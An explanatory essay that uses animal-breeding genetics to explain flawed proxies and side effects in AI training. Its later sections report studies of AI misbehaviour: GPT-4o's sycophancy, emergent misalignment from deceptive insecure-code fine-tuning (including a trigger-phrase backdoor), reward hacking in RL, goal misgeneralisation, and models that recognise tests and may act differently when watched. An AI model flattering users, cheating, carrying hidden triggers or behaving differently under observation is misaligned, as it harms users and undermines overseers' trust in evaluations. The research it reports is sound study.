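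OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for related reasons. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. These measures captured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so the trial was unlikely to expose the signal's bias. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

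In breeding terms, OpenAI added a measurement to its index, which reduced the influence of another measurement that had been preventing an unwanted change. A breeder's formula for the index weights, b, uses the covariances between measurements to adjust all the weights together. Testing each change to a model separately doesn't estimate how the changes will combine.

### How quickly a flaw takes over

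Selecting on a flawed proxy can only favour differences that already exist in the flock, apart from rare new mutations. A hen may learn how to get more food, but her chicks do not inherit what she learned. In RL, the model generates new attempts throughout training, and a trick that scores well becomes more likely in later attempts, so it can spread through the model's behaviour within a single run. Evolution strategies produced no such tricks in the conciseness test, but that was one small experiment.

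Breeding can be fast enough for a poor proxy to do harm. Muir's group selection greatly raised the flock's survival in about three generations, and selection acting on the same genetic variation could presumably have lowered it quickly too.

People also see a farm animal throughout its life, and a dead or featherless hen is easy to notice. A user whom a chatbot has flattered may be pleased with it and may be the only person who reads the conversation. Yet egg producers who saw the injuries mostly responded by trimming beaks, which made pecking less harmful without changing the birds' tendency to peck. OpenAI's change to the system prompt was a similar stopgap, but the company also replaced the model the next day.

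### Breeders' remedies in AI training

The mixtures of reward signals that developers already use partly resemble the selection index, but developers choose the weights largely by experiment, while breeders estimate them from the records of thousands of related animals.

Restricted indexes have two partial counterparts in AI development. One is a penalty for departing from the original model's answers, which prevented reward hacking by gradient-trained models in the conciseness test. Gao and colleagues found, however, that such a penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the original. A restricted index holds particular traits constant, whereas this penalty discourages all change. The other counterpart is a test that can block a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let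 behaviour problems stop a release even when user trials looked good.

Breeders can also observe behaviour directly. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which selecting against observed feather pecking reduced it significantly within three generations. Watching birds for long enough is too expensive for commercial breeding, and it misses genetic differences in how likely a hen is to become a victim. AI developers can check behaviour more easily, because they can save every output and have people or other models check a large sample for a specific fault.

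Selecting whole cages is harder to imitate in AI training. Developers could score a team of copies of one model by the team's joint result, so that no copy would gain by spoiling another's work. Ellen and colleagues' equations support the idea, since ranking individuals by their own records always has positive accuracy when the group members are clones. But a sycophantic model harms its users, who are not part of the team, and a joint score would include that harm only if someone measured it.

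The relevant measurement may also come too late. Ellen and colleagues describe six generations of selection for survival in a commercial hen-breeding company. The company had to mate its birds before it knew much about how long their relatives would live, so selection was weak. In the three generations with an unselected comparison, the selected hens lived 13 days longer, 12 days less and 19 days longer than the unselected hens. In its first announcement of the rollback, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so evidence of how a version affected users over several months would often have arrived after that version was replaced.

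## Unselected traits that change along with the selected one

Even a breeder who could measure milk yield perfectly would change other traits by selecting for it, because some of the genes that raise yield also affect health, fertility or body shape. Geneticists call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response when it is caused by a genetic link to the selected trait. This link appears as a covariance in the G matrix. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can likewise change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

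### Shared genes, neighbouring genes and chance

The most direct link between two traits is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects both. One variant of a cattle gene called DGAT1 raises a cow's yield of milk fat but lowers her yield of milk and protein. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, this variant made up 7 per cent of the gene's copies in Holsteins unselected since 1964. After twenty years of selection, mostly for milk and fat, it made up 29 per cent. It has changed little since the mid-1980s, apparently because selection for fat favours it and selection for milk and protein opposes it. Breeding cannot separate these effects because the same piece of DNA produces all of them.

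Two genes can also be inherited together because they are close to each other on a chromosome, which geneticists call linkage. Selection for a variant that raises milk yield can then also pass on a harmful variant near it until recombination separates the two, which takes longer where recombination is rare. One of the strongest signs of selection in the Holstein genome is in a part of chromosome 23 that contains many immune genes and has an unusually low recombination rate, so selection at a few points there could have changed the whole region.

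Genetic drift can change an unselected trait too, especially when few animals become parents. A single popular bull can spread even a lethal variant through a breed. An experimenter can detect drift by repeating the same selection in several separate lines. A side effect of pleiotropy should appear in all of them, whereas drift will move different lines in different directions.

### The size of a correlated response

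Breeders can predict a correlated response before they select anything:

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_A × σ_Y

X is the selected trait, Y is the trait that changes with it, i is the selection intensity, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_A is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The formula for the change in Y is another form of the accuracy formula for a proxy. A breeder who ranks cows by milk yield is also unintentionally ranking them by a poor proxy for fertility.

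Suppose the breeder again keeps the best tenth of each sex, so that i is 1.755. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.25 and fertility 0.04, which gives square roots of 0.5 and 0.2, and the genetic correlation is −0.3:

CR = 1.755 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.3) × σ_Y = −0.053 σ_Y

Fertility falls by about a twentieth of a standard deviation per generation, while milk yield rises by 0.44 standard deviations. If the variances and the correlation stayed constant, fertility would fall by about one standard deviation in 20 generations, and the average cow would then be less fertile than about 85 per cent of the original herd. The low heritability of fertility gives less protection than might be expected, because the response depends on the square root of heritability. A heritability of 0.04 cuts the response to a fifth, not a twenty-fifth, of what it would be at a heritability of 1.

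The change is easy to miss in any single generation. If a farmer compares 100 cows from one generation with 100 from the next, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the change. The farmer would need about 2,900 cows from each generation to bring the standard error down to half the change. Even then, a wet summer or better veterinary care could explain the difference.

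The numbers in this example are realistic for dairy cattle. American breeders measure fertility by daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates of 0.04 for its heritability and −0.18 for its genetic correlation with protein yield. With that weaker correlation, fertility would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

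### Milk and fertility in American Holsteins

Between 1964 and 2004, the average Holstein's milk yield rose 79 per cent, and the number of days a cow needed to conceive rose by about 30. Fertility declined at a nearly constant rate, but it did not change in the University of Minnesota's unselected line, which rules out poor housing or feeding as the main cause. Breeders were not selecting for lower fertility, and the national programme did not evaluate bulls for their daughters' pregnancy rate until 2003.

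The DNA evidence fits both pleiotropy and linkage. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* compared the selected cattle with the unselected line and found that about 40 per cent of the markers had changed in frequency by 10 percentage points or more. Across all markers, the correlation between effects on milk yield and effects on pregnancy rate was −0.27. Within the regions that selection had changed most, the correlation was −0.30 near known fertility genes and −0.21 elsewhere. This difference supports the idea that variants that harm fertility hitchhiked with variants that raise milk yield, but it is modest and does not show how much pleiotropy and linkage each contributed.

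A correlation of −0.27 is also compatible with many variants improving both traits. Ghiasi and Ghavi Hossein-Zadeh (2026), in *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, sorted 1,427 markers from earlier studies by the direction of their effects. They found 460 that favoured both milk and fertility, 284 that favoured only milk and 294 that favoured only fertility. In a simulation of 50 generations, selection on the 460 alone improved both traits, though milk rose less than half as fast as when selection for milk used all the markers. The simulation left out linkage and drew effect sizes at random. Selecting for milk alone also raised fertility slightly in the simulation, whereas fertility fell in real Holsteins, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a real breed could improve.

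Breeders reversed the decline in fertility partly by selecting for fertility too. Denmark, Finland and Sweden added it to their selection index in 1994, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. The United States added pregnancy rate in 2003 and conception rates in 2010, and pregnancy rates there have risen since about 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that the actual rate rose faster than the genetic trend, so part of the recovery came from better management, including programmes that time insemination. It also reports that, under identical management, first-calf cows in the top quarter for DNA-predicted pregnancy rate conceived 30 days earlier than those in the bottom quarter, a gap as large as the whole loss between 1964 and 2004.

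Reversing the decline is slow when breeders must rely on a cow's own fertility record. In the example above, selecting only for fertility would raise it by 0.07 standard deviations per generation, so repairing 20 generations of decline would take 15 generations. Records on relatives are much more useful. By the standard formula for progeny tests, records on about 420 daughters would give a bull an accuracy of 0.9 for fertility, compared with 0.2 from an animal's own record. A neglected trait is therefore expensive to recover, because someone has to start collecting these records.

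### Broilers

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, now grow almost five times as fast as they did less than half a century ago, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) report in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*. Breast muscle abnormalities have become more common in chickens selected for fast growth. Breeders have added several traits that deteriorated under selection to their breeding goals, but Douhard and colleagues consider it unclear whether these traits get enough weight, or whether the adjustment can prevent new problems.

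Resource allocation theory could, if reliable, let breeders predict such side effects without measuring every genetic correlation. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) describes how an animal bred to put more energy into growth or milk may have less available for other demands, such as fighting infection. Douhard and colleagues tested a version of this idea against existing studies of livestock and laboratory animals. They found little evidence that more productive breeds use less energy to maintain their bodies. Selection for eating less feed generally did reduce maintenance energy, but without harming survival or later reproduction. They conclude that the effects of selection are much harder to predict than the theory suggests. Breeders therefore still need to measure genetic correlations, and they can miss side effects in traits they don't measure.

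### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment on correlated responses began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness, using 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females bred in each generation, and only if they showed friendliness towards a human, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. Those fractions give an average selection intensity of about 1.73, almost the same as in the imaginary dairy herd.

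The foxes' behaviour changed quickly. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev, recalls that the friendliest class, called the "elite", made up 2 per cent of the sixth generation and about 70 per cent of the foxes by the time of the article. The team also reported floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and altered breeding seasons, many of which Darwin had noticed in other domestic animals. Belyaev proposed that selection for tameness had altered systems in the body that affect all these traits. Biologists often cite the experiment as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of changes that accompanies tameness in many species.

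Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, trace Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeding in captivity began in the 1880s. Breeders on Prince Edward Island selected for white markings and other unusual coats, and photographs from the 1920s show foxes that tolerated handling. In 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. All 24 of the experimental foxes whose maternal DNA researchers later examined had Canadian ancestry in the maternal line. Lord and colleagues also collected the published frequencies of the supposed side effects:

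| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Present earlier in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |

Lord and colleagues set three conditions for calling a trait a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait must appear or spread when selection starts, it must be more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals within that population must be more likely to have it. They found no species, including foxes, for which the published evidence met all three. They also think chance alone could explain large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes. If the number of parents had stayed at 30 males and 100 females, genetic drift alone would typically shift the frequency of a variant making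 up 5 per cent of the gene copies by about 1.6 percentage points per generation, or about 5 points over ten generations. The experimenters occasionally brought in foxes from other farms, which would have reduced this effect.

Trut disputed the critique, but according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought*, she acknowledged that under 10 per cent of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but argue that the three conditions are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the supporting comparisons use modern breeds or unsuitable wild relatives. *Shared reproductive disruption,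 not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts the syndrome but proposes a different cause.

Both sides agree that selection made the foxes tamer, and Lord and colleagues note heritable differences in how the selected pups develop socially. The evidence that selection for tameness changed their coats and bodies is much weaker. Reproduction may be an exception, because the selected foxes had a longer breeding season. Lord and colleagues suggest that less frightened animals breed more readily in cages.

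### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight that they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including advice that would harm the user and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

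In two control experiments, models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the model's general behaviour depended on whether supplying the code deceived the user. In another experiment, the flaws appeared in training only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and the resulting model was misaligned only when the phrase was present.

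Later work has reproduced the effect with other training data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when training changes only a very small add-on to the weights. It also notes that tests which score only the fine-tuned model cannot separate new misbehaviour from faults the model already had. Its own tests compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and with a control trained on harmless data. This addresses the same weakness that Lord and colleagues found in the fox experiment.

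One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the network to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and strengthening such a character is an easy way to make sneaky code more probable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by identifying a small set of directions in the network's activations associated with the misaligned character. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the chosen directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Removing them only from the weight updates had no effect, so training could evidently reach the same character by changing other weights.

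This is good evidence that the character existed before the narrow training, as tameness did among the Canadian foxes. It does not establish why training on flawed code strengthens the character, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. Different training sets can also produce different kinds of misalignment, which a single villainous character would not easily explain.

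Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training text instead of the network. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then left it out when they tested the model. The model showed the behaviour much less than after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that a model told to write insecure code, for example, already gives such code a higher probability, so training does less to change its general character. Anthropic researchers found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that the method also worked in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned more widely. When it was told during training that the cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was largely prevented.

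### How far shared weights resemble shared genes

Shared weights resemble pleiotropy mathematically, because they link two behaviours in the training equation as G links two traits in the breeder's equation. Genetic linkage has only a loose counterpart, because weights do not pass to offspring in neighbouring groups. The nearest equivalent is a coincidence in the training data, such as the one in Soubki and colleagues' study, where suggestions were often correct and the models learned to follow them. Genetic drift corresponds to the random movement of weights under evolution strategies.

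Unselected traits can change much faster in AI training than in breeding. American Holsteins lost fertility over forty years, a decline that was hard to see from one generation to the next, while a language model can become broadly misaligned in a single fine-tuning run. The faster change is easier to detect, provided somebody tests the model on something other than its training task, but the developers of a coding model might test only its code.

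AI developers can also undo the change more easily, because they can return to the weights they had before fine-tuning, whereas most breeders have no unselected herd to go back to. Repairing the fine-tuned model itself has had mixed results. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, however, pushing the model's activations towards honesty cut the rate of misaligned answers only from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. Both results may miss some misbehaviour because, as Betley's trigger phrase showed, a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when the right words appear.

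Breeders estimate the G matrix from records of related animals before they select. A developer can calculate the equivalent for a network directly, using the slope of the training error with respect to every weight and the slope of some other behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer to a medical question. The developer multiplies the two slopes for each weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the learning rate. The negative of the result is the expected change in that behaviour after one small step of plain gradient descent. The calculation takes only two backward passes. But the slopes change as the weights do, so a calculation made at the start of training may be wrong after thousands of steps.

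In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations as it read each test question before fine-tuning. These activations predicted how aligned its answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. The training prompts and test questions also shifted the activations in moderately to highly similar directions. This suggests that much of the pattern is already present in the original network, although fitting such a prediction requires fine-tuning a model and scoring its answers first.

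Neither method helps with a behaviour that nobody has thought to test. CDCB's 50 or more traits make at least 1,225 pairs whose genetic correlations matter, and farmers can add traits when they notice something wrong with their cows. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody has a complete list for a language model. Breeders had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) attributes much of the neglect of health and welfare to a preference for traits that are easy to record, such as growth.

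## The same genes or weights in a new environment

Even when breeders measure a trait carefully, the animals they select may do worse than expected in a new environment. The cows that give the most milk in barns with rich feed may not give the most on pasture, because the genes that help a cow turn grain into milk are only partly the ones that help her make milk from grass. This is a genotype-by-environment interaction, in which genetic differences have different effects in different environments, sometimes enough to change which animals rank highest. AI developers have a similar problem with distribution shift, when users put a model into situations that differ from its training and tests.

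### One trait treated as two

Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, proposed treating performance in two environments as two traits with a genetic correlation between them. A bull then has one breeding value for growth in a feedlot, where cattle eat prepared feed in pens, and another for growth on pasture. If breeders select in the feedlot, growth on pasture changes as a correlated response. When selection is equally intense in both places, dividing this response by the response to selecting on pasture directly gives:

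CR / R = r_A × h_test / h_target

Here r_A is the genetic correlation between the environments, and h_test and h_target are the square roots of the heritabilities in the environment where breeders select and the one where the animals will live. Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, also multiplies by the ratio of the selection intensities, since a breeder may be able to test more animals in one environment than in the other.

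In the imaginary dairy herd, selecting the best tenth on ordinary farms raised milk yield by 439 kilograms per generation. Suppose the breeder tests the animals at a central station instead. Uniform conditions there raise the heritability from 0.25 to 0.36, and better feed raises the additive genetic standard deviation from 500 to 700 kilograms. The gain at the station is 1.755 × 0.6 × 700, or 737 kilograms. The gain on ordinary farms depends on the genetic correlation:

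| Genetic correlation between station and farms | Gain on farms per generation | Share of the gain from selecting on the farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 527 kg | 120% |
| 0.8 | 421 kg | 96% |
| 0.6 | 316 kg | 72% |
| 0.3 | 158 kg | 36% |

Selecting at the station is better only if the correlation is above 0.83, the ratio of the square roots of the two heritabilities (0.5 / 0.6). The station's records show the same gain of 737 kilograms in every row, so the breeder cannot use them to tell which row applies. Falconer thought that selecting animals elsewhere would seldom beat selecting them where they will live, and that only a large increase in heritability could justify it.

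Breeders often treat an interaction as important when the genetic correlation between environments falls below 0.8, a rule that *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions* credits to the geneticist Alan Robertson. That study compared Yorkshire pigs in Beijing and Fujian and found correlations of 0.62 for age at 100 kilograms and 0.72 for litter size. Both estimates had standard errors of about 0.15, so the true correlation for litter size could easily be above 0.8.

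### Beef bulls and dairy sires

Cattle breeders in Brazil test young Nellore bulls either on pasture, which takes 294 days, or in feedlots, which takes 168. Most of the bulls' descendants will live on pasture. Raidan, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Selection of performance-tested young bulls and indirect responses in commercial beef cattle*, used the records of 33,013 tested bulls and of related animals in commercial herds to estimate how well each test predicts growth on pasture:

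| Test | Trait | Genetic correlation with the same trait in pasture herds | Response, relative to selecting within those herds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | Daily weight gain | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Feedlot | Daily weight gain | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Pasture | Final weight | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Feedlot | Final weight | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The second row follows from the formula. The heritability of daily gain was 0.26 in feedlot tests and 0.16 in pasture herds, and 0.39 × √(0.26/0.16) is 0.50. Selecting bulls on their daily gain in feedlots would therefore give half as much progress as selecting within the pasture herds, although selecting on final weight would lose nothing. Selecting for daily gain on pasture would also make heifers first calve at a younger age, while selecting for it in feedlots would make no clear difference.

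Raidan and colleagues write that the interaction has "no practical effect" for growth. This fits their comparisons of tests and herds under the same feeding system, but not the second row of the table. They also cite two correlation thresholds, 0.70 and 0.61, below which breeders should run a separate progeny-testing programme for each environment. A correlation of 0.39 is well below both.

Dairy bulls can have daughters in many climates. In *Two approaches to account for genotype-by-environment interactions for production traits*, Ducrocq, Cadet and colleagues (2022) grouped 257,836 South African Holsteins into four regions and treated each region's records as a separate trait. The genetic correlation for milk yield between the Western and Eastern Cape was 0.75. Across all the traits, correlations between regions were usually below 0.8, low enough to change how bulls rank from one region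 to another. Rainfall explained the differences in milk yield better than any other climate measure, probably because farms in dry areas feed their cows a mixed ration instead of grass.

Van Niekerk, Neser and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype by environment interaction under two production systems*, compared herds fed a mixed ration with herds on pasture. More than half of the bulls came from the United States and Canada. The correlation between the two systems was 0.83 to 0.93 for the general level of production, but only 0.40 to 0.60 for persistency, which is how well a cow keeps up her yield as the lactation goes on. The interaction between genotype and environment was therefore larger for persistency, which a single figure for the whole lactation would not have shown.

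Many interactions between genes and environment are small. In *Modelling and estimation of genotype by environment interactions for production traits*, Huquet, Leclerc and Ducrocq (2012) found that correlations between environments were very close to 1 in French dairy cattle, except for some extreme environments. Correlations also vary by trait. *A common reference population from four European Holstein populations increases reliability* reports an average correlation across the four populations of 0.98 for udder depth but 0.70 for fertility.

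Experiments on mice suggest how a gain from selection can fail to carry over to a new environment. *Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) describes one in which Nielsen and Andersen selected mice for growth on either a normal diet or a low-protein diet that cut growth by 16 per cent. After five generations, the correlation between growth on the two diets, calculated from the lines' actual performance, was 0.25 for lines bred to grow faster and 0.29 for lines bred to grow more slowly. Raidan and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which mice selected on a poor diet were leaner than mice selected on a good one when both ate the good diet. Selection had raised growth through different physiological routes, which weighing the mice in only one environment would not have revealed.

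Falconer once suggested that a breeder who wants good performance in both good and poor environments should select for high performance in the poor one. In the 21 comparisons he collected in a 1990 review, selecting against the effect of the environment (upwards in a poor one or downwards in a good one) changed average performance more than selecting with it in 14 cases and less in five. But he also showed that there was no theoretical reason to expect this, so selecting under harsher conditions is not necessarily better.

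### Variation that shows only under stress

A new environment can also reveal genetic differences that had no visible effect before. Geneticists call these differences cryptic genetic variation. The unused genes of the biomorphs were a simple case. In the 1950s, the biologist Conrad Waddington showed that breeders can select on such differences once something exposes them.

Waddington gave fruit fly pupae a heat shock, after which some of the adults lacked a small vein that crosses the wing. He bred from these flies, shocked their offspring and selected again. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* recounts that some flies eventually lacked the vein even without the heat shock. In another experiment, he exposed fly embryos to ether vapour, and in some of them the small balancing organs behind the wings grew to resemble a second pair of wings. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in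 Insects and Other Animals* reports that after fewer than 30 generations, some flies developed these wing-like organs without ether. Waddington called the process genetic assimilation.

Selection could have produced flies that lose the vein without heat even if they inherited no effect of the heat. Suppose a fly loses the vein when the sum of many small genetic and chance effects passes a threshold. Under normal conditions, the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, so about 3 flies in 100,000 lack the vein, too few for a breeder to make much progress. Heat lowers the threshold to a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, and 40 per cent of flies lose the vein. Those flies tend to carry more of the variants that make losing it likely, so breeding from them raises the average. If repeated selection raises it by three standard deviations, the normal threshold is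 only one standard deviation away, and 16 per cent of flies lose the vein without heat.

Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, exposed hidden variation in flies by reducing the function of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold properly, including many that control development. Flies with a mutation that impaired Hsp90, or flies given a drug that blocked it, developed abnormalities in nearly every part of the adult body. The type of abnormality depended on the fly's genetic background, and the effect appeared in wild populations as well as laboratory strains. The experimenters then bred from the abnormal flies. After several generations, according to *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance*, nearly all the flies were abnormal, even with Hsp90 fully restored.

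Most of the evidence supports selection on variants that the flies already carried. A 1996 repeat of the ether experiment found that selection had favoured particular variants of *Ubx*, a gene that controls the development of that part of the body. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, reached the same conclusion from the genomes of flies with extra wing veins. Other changes may also contribute. Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003), in *Evidence for an epigenetic mechanism by which Hsp90 acts as a capacitor*, found that reduced Hsp90 could alter the packaging of the DNA, and that flies passed on this altered state after Hsp90 function returned. It is also uncertain how much genetic assimilation matters outside the laboratory. According to *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, there is no known demonstration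 in a natural population.

### Networks that agree only on the test

Training runs can produce networks that perform similarly on a standard test but differently on other questions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training such as the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

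*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. For example, networks that detected eye disease equally well in ordinary tests varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The training data and test scores did not determine which of many possible solutions a run would find, just as Falconer's weight records did not determine whether his mice would become lean or fat.

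The problem persists with newer methods. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers on artificial tasks and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. Models that differed only in their random seed could succeed or fail. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the training data affect how much seeds matter. In their experiments on English grammar, models trained on data of intermediate diversity and complexity behaved inconsistently across seeds.

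A rough counterpart to Falconer's genetic correlation is the correlation, across many networks, between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found this correlation to be strong for many, but not all, kinds of distribution shift in image recognition. This is compatible with McCoy's result. Miller and colleagues compared networks of very different quality, and a much better network is usually better on both kinds of data, whereas McCoy's networks differed by only 1.2 points on the standard test, which gave a developer almost no basis for choosing among them.

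Inoculation prompting looks like genetic assimilation in reverse. Waddington selected flies that lost a wing vein under heat, and the trait eventually appeared without heat. In contrast, a model trained with an instruction to misbehave misbehaves less often without the instruction than a model given ordinary fine-tuning. The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on how reliably the trigger produces the trait during selection or training. Heat removed the vein in only some flies, so Waddington could choose between them. If it had removed the vein from every fly, he would have had nothing to select, much as an effective instruction leaves little for training to change.

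### Learned goals in new settings

A reinforcement learning agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

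The reward was correct, unlike the flawed proxies that let models cheat on programming tests. Two goals, "reach the coin" and "run to the right", earned the same reward throughout training, and the simpler visual cue seems to have shaped the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gives another example. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a partner that knew it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points.

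The behavior that breeders select for can also have two explanations. A dog that retrieves birds for its owner may be attached to the owner or may simply like carrying things, and a breeder who always tests dogs with their owners present cannot tell which. To separate the explanations, the breeder has to change the conditions, for example by testing the dog with a stranger.

### Testing where the animals will live

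The simplest remedy is to select in the environment where the animals will live, as Falconer recommended. If they will live in many environments, breeders can spread a bull's daughters across them. Interbull, which compares dairy bulls internationally, treats each country's records as a separate trait. With 29 countries, this requires estimating 435 variances and covariances for milk production alone, as Ducrocq and colleagues point out.

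When the environment varies along a scale, such as temperature or feed quality, a reaction norm is a line showing how an animal's expected performance changes along that scale. It takes fewer figures than a separate estimate for each environment. Rauw and Gomez-Raya (2015), in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, describe the ideal as a high, flat line. In one study they review, North American Angus bulls imported into Brazil were more sensitive to the environment than local ones. Estimating slopes takes records from many relatives in varied conditions, which are easier to get for dairy bulls than for most other livestock.

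Developers can copy both remedies. They can include the target environment in training, and varying even a small part of the training can help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Developers can also test a model across a range of conditions and measure how quickly its scores fall, which gives a kind of reaction norm. This is easier for them than for breeders, because they can run the same network in thousands of settings, while breeders have to use a cow's relatives to judge how her genotype would do on other farms. But users may bring a model situations that nobody thought to include, whereas breeders can predict the conditions on a dairy farm in a dry region fairly well.

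### Tests that a model can recognise

Feedlot bulls grow faster than bulls on pasture because they eat more. Cattle do not recognise that they are in a trial, so if a breeder matches the feed, climate and management of the target farm, the result should carry over. A language model, however, has been trained on a lot of text about AI testing, and its output can depend on signs that a conversation is a test.

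Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored each model by how often it gave a test a higher probability than a real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. This shows that models can tell the two apart when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

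Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this recognition reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

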